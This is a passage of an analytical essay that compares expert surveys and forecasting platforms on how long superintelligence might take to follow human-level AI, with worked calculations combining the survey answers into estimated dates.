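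The abstract also leaves out the uncertainty, since a 75% chance within thirty years leaves a 25% chance that superintelligence takes longer or never comes. The word "thereafter" is ambiguous because the sentence before it gives both "2040-2050" for a 50% chance of HLMI and 2075 for a 90% chance, and the thirty years could start from either. Müller and Bostrom are more careful in the body of the paper, where they write that experts gave a low probability to a "fast takeoff", meaning a rapid rise from human-level AI to superintelligence, but a "significant probability" to superintelligence within thirty years.

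Müller and Bostrom tried to make their questions comparable with those of earlier surveys, including one that Sandberg and Bostrom ran at a 2011 conference. But they quote only that survey's first question, about the date of human-level AI, and report no answers from it about the step to superhuman intelligence, so their paper gives no earlier result to compare with the 10% and 75%.

### ESPAI's question

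ESPAI respondents also assumed that HLMI would exist at some point, and gave the probability of "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions" within two years and within thirty years after that. A note in brackets defined "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper".

According to AI Impacts, the median answers in 2016 were a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and a 50% chance within thirty. In both 2022 and 2023, they were 10% and 60%. Only 282 of the 2,778 participants answered the question in 2023, because the researchers gave each person just one of three questions about what might follow HLMI. Neither AI Impacts' announcement of the 2024 results nor Portfolio's report on them includes figures for the gap between HLMI and superintelligence.

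The note in brackets makes the milestone easier to reach than it first appears. HLMI can already do every task more cheaply than human workers, so it could become "vastly cheaper" without gaining any ability. If its running cost halved every five years, it would be 64 times cheaper after thirty years. If the cost halved every eighteen months, the doubling time for processor speed in Bostrom's 1998 paper, it would be about a million times cheaper. Yet a respondent who answered 60% gave a 40% chance that, after thirty years, machines would be neither vastly cheaper than people nor vastly more capable at all professions.

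Some respondents may not have taken much notice of the brackets. Others may have been thinking of work such as bricklaying, for which a machine also needs motors, materials and energy, and the prices of these may not fall as quickly as the price of computing. The answers of those who did take the brackets literally may overstate the chance of superintelligence as Bostrom defines it, because a machine of ordinary ability is not a superintelligence, however cheap it is.

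Both surveys told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption when they estimated the date of HLMI. Neither survey repeated this instruction when it asked how long superintelligence would take after HLMI. A respondent who thought the technical step was easy could therefore still give a low probability, to allow for a war in the years after HLMI or for governments banning anything more advanced.

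### The feedback argument

Questions about the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence usually draw on the theory that AI could speed up its own improvement. Human researchers have done most of the work of improving AI so far, and their number is limited. If AI systems could do this research, a company could add researchers by running more copies. These would produce better AI, which would be better at AI research, and each round could be faster than the last. I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion" is the best-known version of this argument.

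Whether automating AI research would cause an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly the research gets harder. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which reports interviews with 25 researchers, gives a definition credited to the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an explosion happens when investing thought in improving thought makes further investment yield returns faster.

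An invented example shows why the returns matter. Suppose the first doubling of AI's research ability takes a year, and each doubling makes research twice as fast.

- **Each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the one before.** The doublings take 12 months, 9 months, just under 7 months and so on. However many there are, they take less than four years in total, so ability would shoot up until it ran into some physical limit.
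- **Each doubling takes twice as much work.** Every doubling takes a year. Progress is fast but doesn't accelerate beyond that.
- **Each doubling takes three times as much work.** The doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though machines are doing the research.

AI research also needs computer chips for experiments, and more researchers can't fully make up for a shortage of chips. The median ESPAI respondent in 2022 estimated that AI would have made 25% less progress over the previous decade with half as much research effort. The estimate was 60% less progress if the cost of computing hardware had fallen by a factor of five instead of twenty. Respondents evidently thought hardware mattered more than the number of researchers.

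If the same relationship between effort and progress held at much larger scales, making AI progress ten times faster through research effort alone would take about 260 times as much effort. This extrapolates far beyond the survey question, which asked about halving the number of researchers. Still, it suggests that the typical respondent could accept that AI will do AI research and doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow. It doesn't rule out an explosion, since software is easy to copy, but the copies would need hardware to run on.

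There is now some evidence that the feedback has begun, long before machines can do every task. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes a November 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was, very roughly, twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. They measured progress by scores on well-specified tests. The figure is hard to check because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but found it hard to say how much. Even if the estimate is right, a twofold speed-up at one company is much less than most versions of the argument predict.

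Many researchers also expect the feedback to start early. In the Cybernews survey, 26.2% thought that AI could already improve itself, and Playtech reports that another 21.4% expected this within two years. The combined share, 47.6%, is almost the same as for AGI. Only 2.9% thought that AI would never improve itself.

The gap between HLMI, as ESPAI defines it, and superintelligence could be very short if AI starts improving itself before HLMI arrives. An AI can do AI research without being able to wire a house or perform surgery. If it spent ten years improving itself before machines mastered the last manual tasks, it might be far beyond human scientists by the time HLMI arrived. Machines would still have to become vastly better or cheaper at the manual work too, but very capable AI engineers would be working on the problem.

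### What researchers thought of the argument

ESPAI also asked respondents to rate the feedback argument. In the survey's version, if AI does nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and this could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. AI Impacts gives the 2023 ratings, and its page on the 2022 survey gives the earlier ones.

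| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 25% | 20% | 23% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| About even (41–60%) | 22% | 21% | 24% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |

The median answer was "about even chance" in all three waves, but fewer than a quarter of researchers chose that answer in any wave, and the rest were spread across the whole scale. More respondents doubted the argument than supported it. In 2023, 47% of the 299 respondents thought it was probably wrong, and 29% thought it was probably right.

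Even supporters of the argument weren't necessarily forecasting an intelligence explosion, because it covers only what the feedback "could" do if AI took over nearly all research. People can agree with it and still expect humans to keep doing a large part of that research.

Since these surveys, some prominent researchers have shown serious interest in the idea of an intelligence explosion. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among its co-authors, along with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. This doesn't show whether the wider field has changed its mind since 2023.

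The third ESPAI question asked how likely it was that machine intelligence would dramatically increase the rate of global technological improvement, "e.g. by a factor of ten". In each of the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, the median answers were 20% within two years of HLMI and 80% within thirty years.

Respondents therefore thought a tenfold speed-up of technology was more likely than machines vastly better than humans. Someone who held both median thirty-year estimates, 80% for the speed-up and 60% for the machines, would see at least a 20% chance of getting the speed-up without the machines. In principle, millions of machines with roughly the ability of a good engineer could greatly accelerate technology, even if none of them was a superintelligence on its own.

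It's harder to reconcile with the words "vastly cheaper". Ten years of technological progress at ten times the normal rate would equal a century of ordinary progress, and cheaper machines ought to be one of the first results. A respondent could avoid the conflict by expecting the speed-up near the end of the thirty years. Nobody may have noticed the conflict, either, since different people answered the two questions.

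Grace and colleagues conclude that the median participant "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion" but thought it a substantial possibility. This is a reasonable summary of the two-year answers. But the thirty-year answers give an 80% chance of technology improving ten times as fast, which is a forecast of enormous change, even if it takes decades.

### Why doesn't a higher starting point shorten the gap?

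Müller and Bostrom's HLMI must match a typical human in most professions, whereas ESPAI's must outperform human workers at every task. ESPAI's HLMI is therefore closer to superintelligence, so its respondents should have given higher probabilities that superintelligence would soon follow. Yet the median probability of superintelligence within two years of HLMI was the same in both surveys, and the median for thirty years was 15 to 25 percentage points lower in ESPAI.

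The choice of respondents explains much of this. Few of ESPAI's respondents would have been as committed to building general AI as the AGI group. The closest matches in the earlier survey are the most-cited authors, whose medians were 5% and 50%, and the Greek association, whose medians were 5% and 55%. ESPAI's 2016 figures of 10% and 50% are not low compared with these. Its probability for two years is twice as high, but the two earlier groups had fewer than 30 respondents each, and a difference between 5% and 10% could easily be due to chance.

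ESPAI's thirty-year answers weren't clearly higher than those of similar researchers, perhaps partly because ESPAI also raised the end point. Müller and Bostrom's superintelligence had to excel in "most professions", so it could fall short in the hardest ones, whereas ESPAI's had to be vastly better than people at all of them. HLMI arrives when machines master the last task, and they may be only slightly better than people at it at first. There is also a limit to how well some work can be done. For example, a train driver who is never late and never has an accident is hard to improve on, except by costing less.

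According to Alliancy's figures from the Cybernews survey, more respondents thought a fundamental breakthrough was necessary for superintelligence than for AGI, which suggests that researchers see superintelligence as a separate challenge. But AGI in that survey is only as good as a well-trained person, so the comparison is weak evidence about the shorter step from ESPAI's HLMI. The words "vastly cheaper" also make ESPAI's end point easier to reach, which should offset at least some of the difficulty of "all professions".

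The numbers in the questions may have influenced the answers too. Both surveys asked about two years and thirty years, which many people probably read as "almost immediately" and "eventually". Someone who vaguely feels that superintelligence is unlikely to come at once but will probably come eventually might answer 10% and 60% for almost any definition of human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom note that predictions about AI tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so", no matter when people make them.

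The stability of the answers supports this explanation. Between 2016 and 2023, ESPAI's date for HLMI moved from 2061 to 2047, but the chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI stayed at 10%. This isn't conclusive, because people may change their minds about when HLMI will arrive but not about what follows. Respondents also tend to give round numbers, so the median can stay at 10% while opinions shift. The prompts also can't fully explain the answers. With the same two periods, ESPAI respondents gave 20% and 80% for the tenfold speed-up, and the thirty-year medians of Müller and Bostrom's groups ranged from 50% to 90%.

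Respondents may not have thought much about the definition of HLMI, and may instead have estimated the time to superintelligence from a general idea of "human-level AI". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz suspects something similar in *AI Impacts Survey*, a commentary on the 2023 results. Researchers had put full automation of labor decades after HLMI, and he asked whether they really expected AI to do AI research better and more cheaply than people for two generations while the world stayed fairly normal. He thought they were choosing not to think about it too hard.

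This would also fit the small effect of the looser definition in the 2019 survey by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues. It seems to explain the missing increase better than the harder end point does, because a respondent who compared ESPAI's two definitions closely would have noticed that a large fall in price was enough. The prompts probably made it easier to answer without looking closely.

ESPAI could test these explanations by splitting respondents to the gap question at random, giving half Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI and half ESPAI's own, with the same end point for both. If the two halves gave the same answers, the starting definition would have made no difference. A second random split, with some respondents asked about 5 and 15 years and others about 2 and 30, would show how much the choice of years affects the answers. If it has little influence, the 5-year and 15-year answers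 should lie between the 2-year and 30-year ones, and all four should form a single smooth curve.

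## What the gap adds to the human-level date

Survey answers about the gap give a calendar date for superintelligence only when combined with a forecast for human-level AI. For Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey, this gives a 50% chance of superintelligence by about 2058, 18 years after the survey's median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This date and the other estimates below are rough new calculations from the published answers, not results the surveys reported. Readers can reproduce them in a spreadsheet.

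### From two probabilities to a median gap

The median gap is the number of years after HLMI at which the chance of superintelligence reaches 50%. The surveys asked only for the chance within two years and within thirty years. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave median chances of 10% and 75%, so their 50% point lies between two and thirty years, and finding it requires a curve that joins the two answers.

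A lognormal curve is a reasonable choice for the gap, which might last six months or a century. It assumes that the logarithm of the gap follows a normal distribution, so the gap can't be negative but can be very long.

On a normal distribution, the 10% point is 1.28 standard deviations below the median and the 75% point is 0.67 above it, so the two answers are 1.96 standard deviations apart (before rounding). The natural logarithms of 2 and 30 are 0.69 and 3.40, which are 2.71 apart. One standard deviation is therefore 2.71 ÷ 1.96, or 1.38. The logarithm of the median gap is 0.69 + 1.28 × 1.38, or 2.47, so the median gap is about 12 years.

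The table gives the same calculation for the other answers, along with the result of simply drawing a straight line between the two points.

| Chance within 2 and 30 years | Who gave these medians | Median gap, lognormal curve | Median gap, straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 75% | All respondents, 2012–13 | 12 years | 19 years |
| 10% and 60% | ESPAI, 2022 and 2023 | 19 years | 24 years |
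| 10% and 50% | ESPAI, 2016 | 30 years | 30 years |

The last row doesn't depend on a curve, because the median answer for thirty years was 50%. In the other rows, any curve that passes through the two points and never falls fits the answers, so the median gap in the first row could be anything from just over two years to just under thirty. Someone who expects either a very fast advance or a very slow one might put most of the probability in the first five years and hardly any in the next twenty-five. Someone who thinks superintelligence will need a new generation of chip factories might do the reverse.

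The straight line is less natural than the lognormal curve, which slows gradually. On the straight line, the chance of superintelligence rises by five percentage points a year for two years, then abruptly slows to 2.3 points a year. But a gamma curve, the kind Grace and colleagues fit to their HLMI answers, also slows gradually, and it gives a median gap of about 15 years.

A survey that asked about ten years after HLMI, as well as two and thirty, could distinguish between the lognormal curve in the first row and the straight line. At ten years, the lognormal curve has reached 45% and the straight line 29%.

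### Combining the gap with the HLMI forecast

Superintelligence can arrive by 2058 in many ways. HLMI might come in 2030 and superintelligence within 28 years of it, or HLMI might come in 2051 and superintelligence within seven. The total probability is the sum over all the possible HLMI years. For a target year *T* and each possible HLMI year *t* up to *T*:

P(superintelligence by *T*) = sum of [P(HLMI in *t*) × P(gap is at most *T* − *t*)]

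A short version of the calculation replaces the whole HLMI forecast with five equally likely years, those at its 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% points. Müller and Bostrom give medians of 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the 10%, 50% and 90% points. The 30% and 70% years must be interpolated. A lognormal curve on each side of the median, with time counted from the survey, puts them at about 2030 and 2051.

The next table uses the 12-year lognormal gap and takes 2058 as the target year.

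| HLMI arrives in | Years left until 2058 | Chance that superintelligence has followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 36 | 79% |
| 2030 | 28 | 73% |
| 2040 | 18 | 62% |
| 2051 | 7 | 35% |
| 2075 | None | 0% |
| Average | | 50% |

(The HLMI years are those that respondents considered possible in 2012–13. The calculation reconstructs their forecast, so it keeps 2022 even though that year has passed.)

Adding the median gap to the median HLMI date would have given 2052, but the same calculation gives only a 39% chance of superintelligence by then.

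The phrase "less than 30 years thereafter" in the paper's abstract could mean by 2070 or by 2105. On the full curve, the calculated chance of superintelligence is 61% by 2070 and 87% by 2105.

### Why the medians don't add up

Averages can be added, so if two stages of a journey each take an average of five hours, the whole journey takes an average of ten. Medians don't add up this way when the delays are lopsided.

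Suppose each of the journey's two stages is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 12 hours, independently of the other. The median is 2 hours for each stage but 13 hours for the whole journey, rather than 4. The nine equally likely combinations have totals of 2, 3, 3, 4, 13, 13, 14, 14 and 24 hours, and the middle one is 13. The journey is long if either stage takes 12 hours, which happens in five of the nine combinations.

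The HLMI date and the gap after it are both skewed toward a later arrival of superintelligence. On these answers, HLMI can't arrive much earlier than 2022, but it could arrive long after 2075. The 12-year lognormal gap has an average of about 31 years, because a small share of possible gaps last a century or more. Either a late HLMI or a long gap would be enough to push superintelligence well past 2052.

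### How much the assumptions matter

The date of 2058 rests on several choices. Each row below changes one of them.

| Change to the calculation | 50% date for superintelligence |
|---|---|
| None | 2058 |
| Ten equally likely HLMI years instead of five | 2059 |
| Straight lines between the published HLMI years | 2062 |
| Straight line for the gap instead of a lognormal curve | 2060 |
| Early HLMI always goes with a short gap | 2052 |
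| Mean gap answers (19% and 62%) instead of medians | 2069 |
| Each of the four groups calculated separately, then averaged by size | 2064–65 |

Using a straight line for the gap instead of a lognormal curve makes the median gap seven years longer but moves the date of superintelligence by only two years. The shift is small because the straight line, if it continues past thirty years, reaches 100% after 41 years, which rules out the very long gaps that the lognormal curve allows.

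#### Are the two delays independent?

The formula assumes that the length of the gap doesn't depend on when HLMI arrives. This may not hold, because if AI research turns out to be easier than expected, HLMI will probably come early and superintelligence soon after it. In the extreme case, where a later HLMI date always means a longer gap, the median gap can be added to the median HLMI date, which gives a median date of 2052 for superintelligence.

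A late HLMI could also be followed by a shorter gap. If a hard software problem delayed HLMI while chips kept getting cheaper, its developers could run an enormous number of copies from the start, and superintelligence might follow quickly. But pairing the earliest HLMI dates with the longest gaps gives a date between 2057 and 2059, practically the same as assuming independence. Assuming independence therefore makes the date at most six years too late, as long as the other inputs are right.

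Across the four groups in the survey, early dates seem to go with short gaps, at least when comparing people. The next table repeats the calculation for each group, using its own medians for both questions.

| Group | HLMI | Median gap | Superintelligence | Difference between the dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conferences | 2040 | 7 years | 2050 | 10 years |
| Philosophy and theory conference | 2048 | 19 years | 2078 | 30 years |
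| Most-cited authors | 2050 | 30 years | 2082 | 32 years |
| Greek association | 2050 | 25 years | 2086 | 36 years |
| All | 2040 | 12 years | 2058 | 18 years |

The AGI group dated HLMI ten years earlier than the most-cited authors did. For superintelligence, the difference grows to 32 years, because the people who expected HLMI soonest also expected the shortest wait between HLMI and superintelligence.

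The whole-sample date of 2058 is also at least 20 years earlier than the dates for three of the four groups, because the AGI group weighs so heavily in the overall medians. 2082 better represents what established AI researchers thought than 2058 does, although it comes from only 29 people.

#### Nobody gave the median answers

The calculation treats the two medians as one person's answers, though perhaps no respondent gave both. In an invented example with three respondents, one gives a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI and 20% within thirty, another gives 5% and 90%, and the third gives 50% and 75%. The medians are 10% and 75%, as in the real survey, but nobody gave that pair of answers. A lognormal curve fitted to the medians puts the median gap at 12 years, but curves fitted to each respondent's answers put it at thousands of years for the first, nine for the second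 and two for the third.

The real answers were similarly spread out, which is why the mean answers give such a different result. With means of 19% and 62%, the median gap is 15 years, only three more than before, but the date of superintelligence moves 11 years later, to 2069. These means reflect both people who expect superintelligence almost immediately and people who doubt it will come within a lifetime. The fitted curve has to be much wider to cover both, and the long gaps delay the date more than the short ones bring it forward.

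A better method would be to do the calculation separately for each person who answered both questions, then combine the results. This would preserve any link between a person's HLMI date and their gap, but it requires the individual answers, not just the published medians.

#### What if superintelligence never follows?

A lognormal curve rises towards 100%, so using one means assuming that superintelligence is certain to follow HLMI eventually. Some respondents surely doubted this, but the survey had no question about it.

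The simplest correction for a 10% chance that superintelligence never follows human-level AI is to multiply every gap probability by 0.9, which moves the 50% date from 2058 to 2063. However, this also lowers the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of human-level AI from the 75% that respondents gave to 67.5%. Their 75% already accounted for any doubts about whether superintelligence was possible, since the remaining 25% includes the chance that it never arrives.

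A more faithful correction fits a new curve that still passes through 10% and 75% but levels off at 90%. The 50% date is then between 2057 and 2058, almost the same as before. The uncorrected curve reaches a 90% chance of superintelligence in about 2118, but the corrected curve never reaches 90%.

Müller and Bostrom left the "never" answers out of their HLMI medians, so those medians don't reflect doubts that HLMI will ever arrive. If the five HLMI years share a 90% chance and HLMI has a 10% chance of never arriving, the date for superintelligence does move to 2063.

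### The gap in ESPAI's forecasts

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) defines HLMI much more strictly, so its answers about the gap should be added to its own HLMI forecast. The two ways of describing that forecast give rather different results.

The first is closest to the calculation for Müller and Bostrom. It uses the median answers in the fixed-probabilities format from 2023, which Adamczewski lists as 5, 20 and 50 years. Combining these with gap answers of 10% and 60% gives a 50% chance of superintelligence within about 50 years, 30 years later than for HLMI.

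The second starts from the pooled forecast behind the headline date of 2047, which has such a long tail that it doesn't reach 80% until 2110. Adding the gap puts the 50% date for superintelligence at about 2090, give or take a few years depending on how one fills in the HLMI curve. This is 43 years after the HLMI date, more than twice the median gap of 19 years.

The difference matters to anyone who starts from a published headline date. Sarma and colleagues, for example, lead their review with 2047 for human-level AI. A reader who added the 19-year gap would expect superintelligence in 2066, but the pooled forecast gives only about a 35% chance of it by then.

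Neither calculation can be repeated properly for the 2024 wave until its answers about the gap are available. Adding 19 years to the newest HLMI date, 2042, gives 2061, but that is probably too early for the same reason.

### The gap compared with the wording

ESPAI also lets readers compare the effect of the gap with the effect of asking about full automation of labor (FAOL) instead of HLMI.

| Forecast | From HLMI to superintelligence | From HLMI to FAOL |
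|---|---|---|
| Median answers, probabilities given, 2023 | About 30 years | 50 years |
| Pooled forecast, 2023 | About 43 years | 69 years |
| Pooled forecast, 2024 | Not known | 56 years |

In both 2023 comparisons, the change of wording moves the date about 1.6 times as far as the step from HLMI to superintelligence does, even though the two wordings describe almost the same achievement. The step to superintelligence is supposed to be a huge advance, from machines slightly better than human workers to machines vastly better.

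When both forecasts have long tails, the step to superintelligence moves the date further than the median gap of 12 to 30 years, so its effect is closer to the 56-year difference between HLMI and FAOL than the medians suggest. The gap answers may also be too high or too low, and forecasting models that simulate AI speeding up its own development can give far shorter gaps. A shorter gap would make the wording even more important by comparison. If superintelligence followed HLMI within a year, their dates would be almost the same, but the 56-year difference between HLMI and FAOL would remain.

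A reader who sees an expert forecast for "human-level AI" therefore learns more by checking exactly what the respondents were asked than by estimating how long superintelligence would take afterwards. Even a fairly small change, such as raising the milestone from 90% to 99% of paid tasks, can matter as much as the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence.

A superintelligence date calculated from a human-level forecast should likewise use the whole forecast instead of its median, and a gap question with the same definition of human-level AI. Adding 19 years to the FAOL date of 2098, to get 2117, meets neither condition.

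## Panels, platforms and models that date several milestones

In the surveys, the median gap between human-level AI and superintelligence is 12 to 30 years. Forecasters who follow AI closely tend to expect a much shorter gap. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median gap between a weak form of AGI and superintelligence was about 33 months in October 2025. Eli Lifland, who helped build a detailed model of AI progress, thought superintelligence would probably follow the automation of coding within three years. A large expert panel that answers new questions every month has forecast when AGI will arrive, but its published highlights include no date for superintelligence.

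### LEAP's date for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), whose experts include AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people who work in the industry. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have a track record of accurate forecasts, and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026.

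LEAP defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor. The human standard is fixed at 2025 performance, so it doesn't rise as people get better AI tools. A footnote in the same article describes a harder milestone, in which AI exceeds the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

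Panelists first gave the probability that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. They then estimated when this would happen, assuming it does. The median expert gave an 80% chance and a median date of 2050. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

Assuming that the panel agrees by 2100 makes the date earlier, because it excludes every future in which the panel agrees later or never. Multiplying the experts' conditional probabilities by 0.8 accounts for those futures.

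| Year | Chance by then, assuming agreement before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

If the overall chance rises in a straight line between 2050 and 2065, it reaches 50% in about 2057. This is approximate, since it treats the medians of separate answers as one person's forecast, but it shows that the year by which experts see an even chance of AGI is later than 2050. The difference is larger for people who doubt that AGI will arrive before 2100. Someone who gives it a 40% chance of arriving by then can still answer 2050 to the second question, although her overall forecast doesn't reach 50% this century.

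Forecasts on this question also depend on when more than half of a panel will agree that AGI exists, which may be later than when AGI arrives. Opinion could stay divided for years before then. In the Cybernews survey, 22.3% of researchers already thought AGI existed, under a looser definition.

The highlights of this wave and of LEAP's first three waves, in 2025, include no date for superintelligence. The closest milestone is a "rapid" scenario for AI progress, which some press coverage equated with superintelligence.

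### A vote share reported as a probability

In LEAP's rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. Gizmodo reported that experts gave this scenario only a 23% chance. It said the scenario closely resembled Silicon Valley's descriptions of superintelligence, and concluded that superintelligent AI would arrive much later than technology leaders had promised.

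The rapid scenario is ambitious, but it doesn't require AI to greatly exceed the best humans in practically every field. A Pulitzer-worthy novel, for example, only matches the work of the best human novelists. The question also only covered the period up to 2030, so an expert who expected superintelligence in 2032 could have given the scenario a very low figure.

LEAP offered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% would choose rapid and 28% slow. The institute's original report presented these figures as the chances of the scenarios, but they are predictions of what panelists would choose.

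In November 2025, critics objected that the report had omitted the words "best match", since reality could be closest to the rapid scenario without including everything in it. They also objected that it had confused a share of votes with a probability. If a candidate is forecast to win 55% of the vote, her chance of winning isn't 55% and may well be close to 100%.

An expert who predicts that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid" could put the chance of a majority choosing it anywhere from zero to almost 46%. If she is sure that the share will be exactly 23%, she sees no chance of a majority. But her average prediction would also be about 23% if she saw a 46% chance that just over half will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will.

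The institute accepted the criticism and reworded the report and its online summary. Both now give the share of panelists that the average expert expects to choose each scenario. For the 2026 question about AGI, experts estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, which avoids the problem.

### Experts and superforecasters

LEAP compares the AI forecasts of experts with those of superforecasters, who earned their reputation mostly on geopolitical questions. In the 2026 wave, superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than the experts on some questions. For software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours, the median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2028, the median expert by 2030, and the median member of the public by 2037.

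Superforecasters' views had also shifted more than experts' since 2025. LEAP asked both groups to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where level 7 is a "technology of the decade" and level 8 a "technology of the century". Among the people who answered in both years, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

Superforecasters have a good record on other subjects but have made large errors about AI. In an earlier study by the same institute, according to Gizmodo, experts in 2022 expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2035. A Google system reached that standard in July 2025, so the experts were off by five years and the superforecasters by ten. The superforecasters' record on other subjects is therefore not enough reason to trust their date of 2047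 for AGI more than the experts' 2050.

LEAP's experts also differed surprisingly little by profession. In the first three waves, 7.8% of comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists showed statistically significant differences, when about 5% would by chance alone. This is some evidence that adding company staff to a survey would not make its dates much earlier. However, only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at one of five leading AI companies, so LEAP could easily miss a difference specific to those companies.

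### Metaculus' gap question

Metaculus collects forecasts from anyone who signs up and combines them into a community prediction. Its two main AGI questions ask when the first "weakly general" and "general" AI systems will be devised, tested and publicly announced.

According to Longterm Wiki, which reproduces the criteria, the general system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges use text, images and audio to try to expose it. It must also have general robotic capabilities and score highly on two benchmarks, MMLU for general knowledge and APPS for programming. Longterm Wiki cautions that a system could meet every criterion and still be unable to replace human workers. The tests for the weakly general system are easier and don't include robotics.

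In late October 2025, the community's median dates were September 2027 for the weak system and June 2033 for the general one. By July 26, 2026, the weak system's date had moved eleven months later, to August 2028, and the general system's had moved eight months earlier, to October 2032. The interval between them shrank from nearly six years to about four.

Metaculus users also forecast how long it would take to get from weak AGI to "the first superintelligent AI", in response to *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, a question by the user casens (2021). The table gives the median and the middle half of the community's forecast on three dates. The first row comes from a copy of the question, and the other two come from Metaculus and a later Metaculus page.

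| Date | Forecasters | Median gap | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 283 | 42 months | 12 months to 12 years |
| July 2025 | 320 | 30 months | 8 months to 10 years |
| October 2025 | 332 | 33 months | 9 months to 11 years |

The median fell by a year between November 2024 and July 2025, then rose slightly. The forecast had a very long tail throughout. In July 2025, it gave a 12% chance that superintelligence would take more than 50 years after weak AGI.

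A similar question concerns the wait for a superintelligent "oracle", a system that answers questions instead of acting in the world. In Metaculus' *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020), the median rose only slightly between February and late October 2025, from 19 months to 22, but the upper quartile rose from about eight years to thirteen as the community gave more weight to a very long wait.

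#### Superintelligence before general AI?

Adding the October 2025 gap of 33 months to the weak AGI date of September 2027 gives mid-2030 for superintelligence, three years before the community's date for general AI, which should be the easier milestone.

Part of the explanation is that these delays are skewed, so their medians can't simply be added. A rough new calculation uses the quartiles of both forecasts to fit a lognormal curve on each side of each median. If the length of the gap doesn't depend on when weak AGI arrives, the median date for superintelligence is about mid-2033, the same as for general AI. If early weak AGI is always followed by a short gap, the median date remains mid-2030.

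Robotics may explain some of the rest, because a machine could be superintelligent at intellectual work but not meet the general AI question's criteria because it lacked a capable robot. Different people also answered the questions. About 1,800 forecasters predicted when general AI would arrive, but only 332 estimated the gap, and people who choose to forecast superintelligence may expect faster progress.

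There are other reasons for some caution about the gap estimate. When a reader asked one AI safety researcher for his own answer, he declined because he thought it might depend on fine details of the definitions. The question is also scheduled to resolve in 2200. A forecaster who expects a gap of a century won't live to see her score, so the usual reward for accuracy gives her little incentive to be careful.

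### The AI Futures Project's chain of milestones

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published a scenario called *AI 2027* in April 2025, in which AI automates its own development and becomes superintelligent. Its later forecasting model uses a series of milestones instead of one definition of AGI. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines them as follows:

| Milestone | What the AI can do |
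|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | All the coding at a leading AI developer, replacing its human coders |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | All AI research and development, with judgment about research that matches the best human researcher's |
| Superintelligent AI Researcher | Exceed the developer's best researcher by twice the distance between that person and its median researcher |
| Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | At least match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
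| Artificial superintelligence (ASI) | Exceed the best humans by twice the distance between them and the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks |

The last definition puts a number on "greatly", which Bostrom's definitions leave vague. It would still be hard to tell when a novelist or diplomat, for example, is twice as far ahead. The project says its model converts research ability into general ability only very roughly, so the dates for TED-AI and ASI are less reliable than those for AC.

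Daniel Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the model's authors, adjust its results using their own judgment. At the end of 2025, Lifland's median for AC was mid-2032, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 90% chance by 2085. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives their January medians for TED-AI as December 2030 (Kokotajlo) and January 2035 (Lifland).

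Kokotajlo's and Lifland's ranges for superintelligence (ASI) each span more than a century. According to a forum comment, as of January 2026 Kokotajlo saw a 10% chance of ASI by 2027 and a 90% chance by 2195, while Lifland's years for the same probabilities were 2028 and 2165. These figures are second-hand, so they are less certain than the medians for TED-AI.

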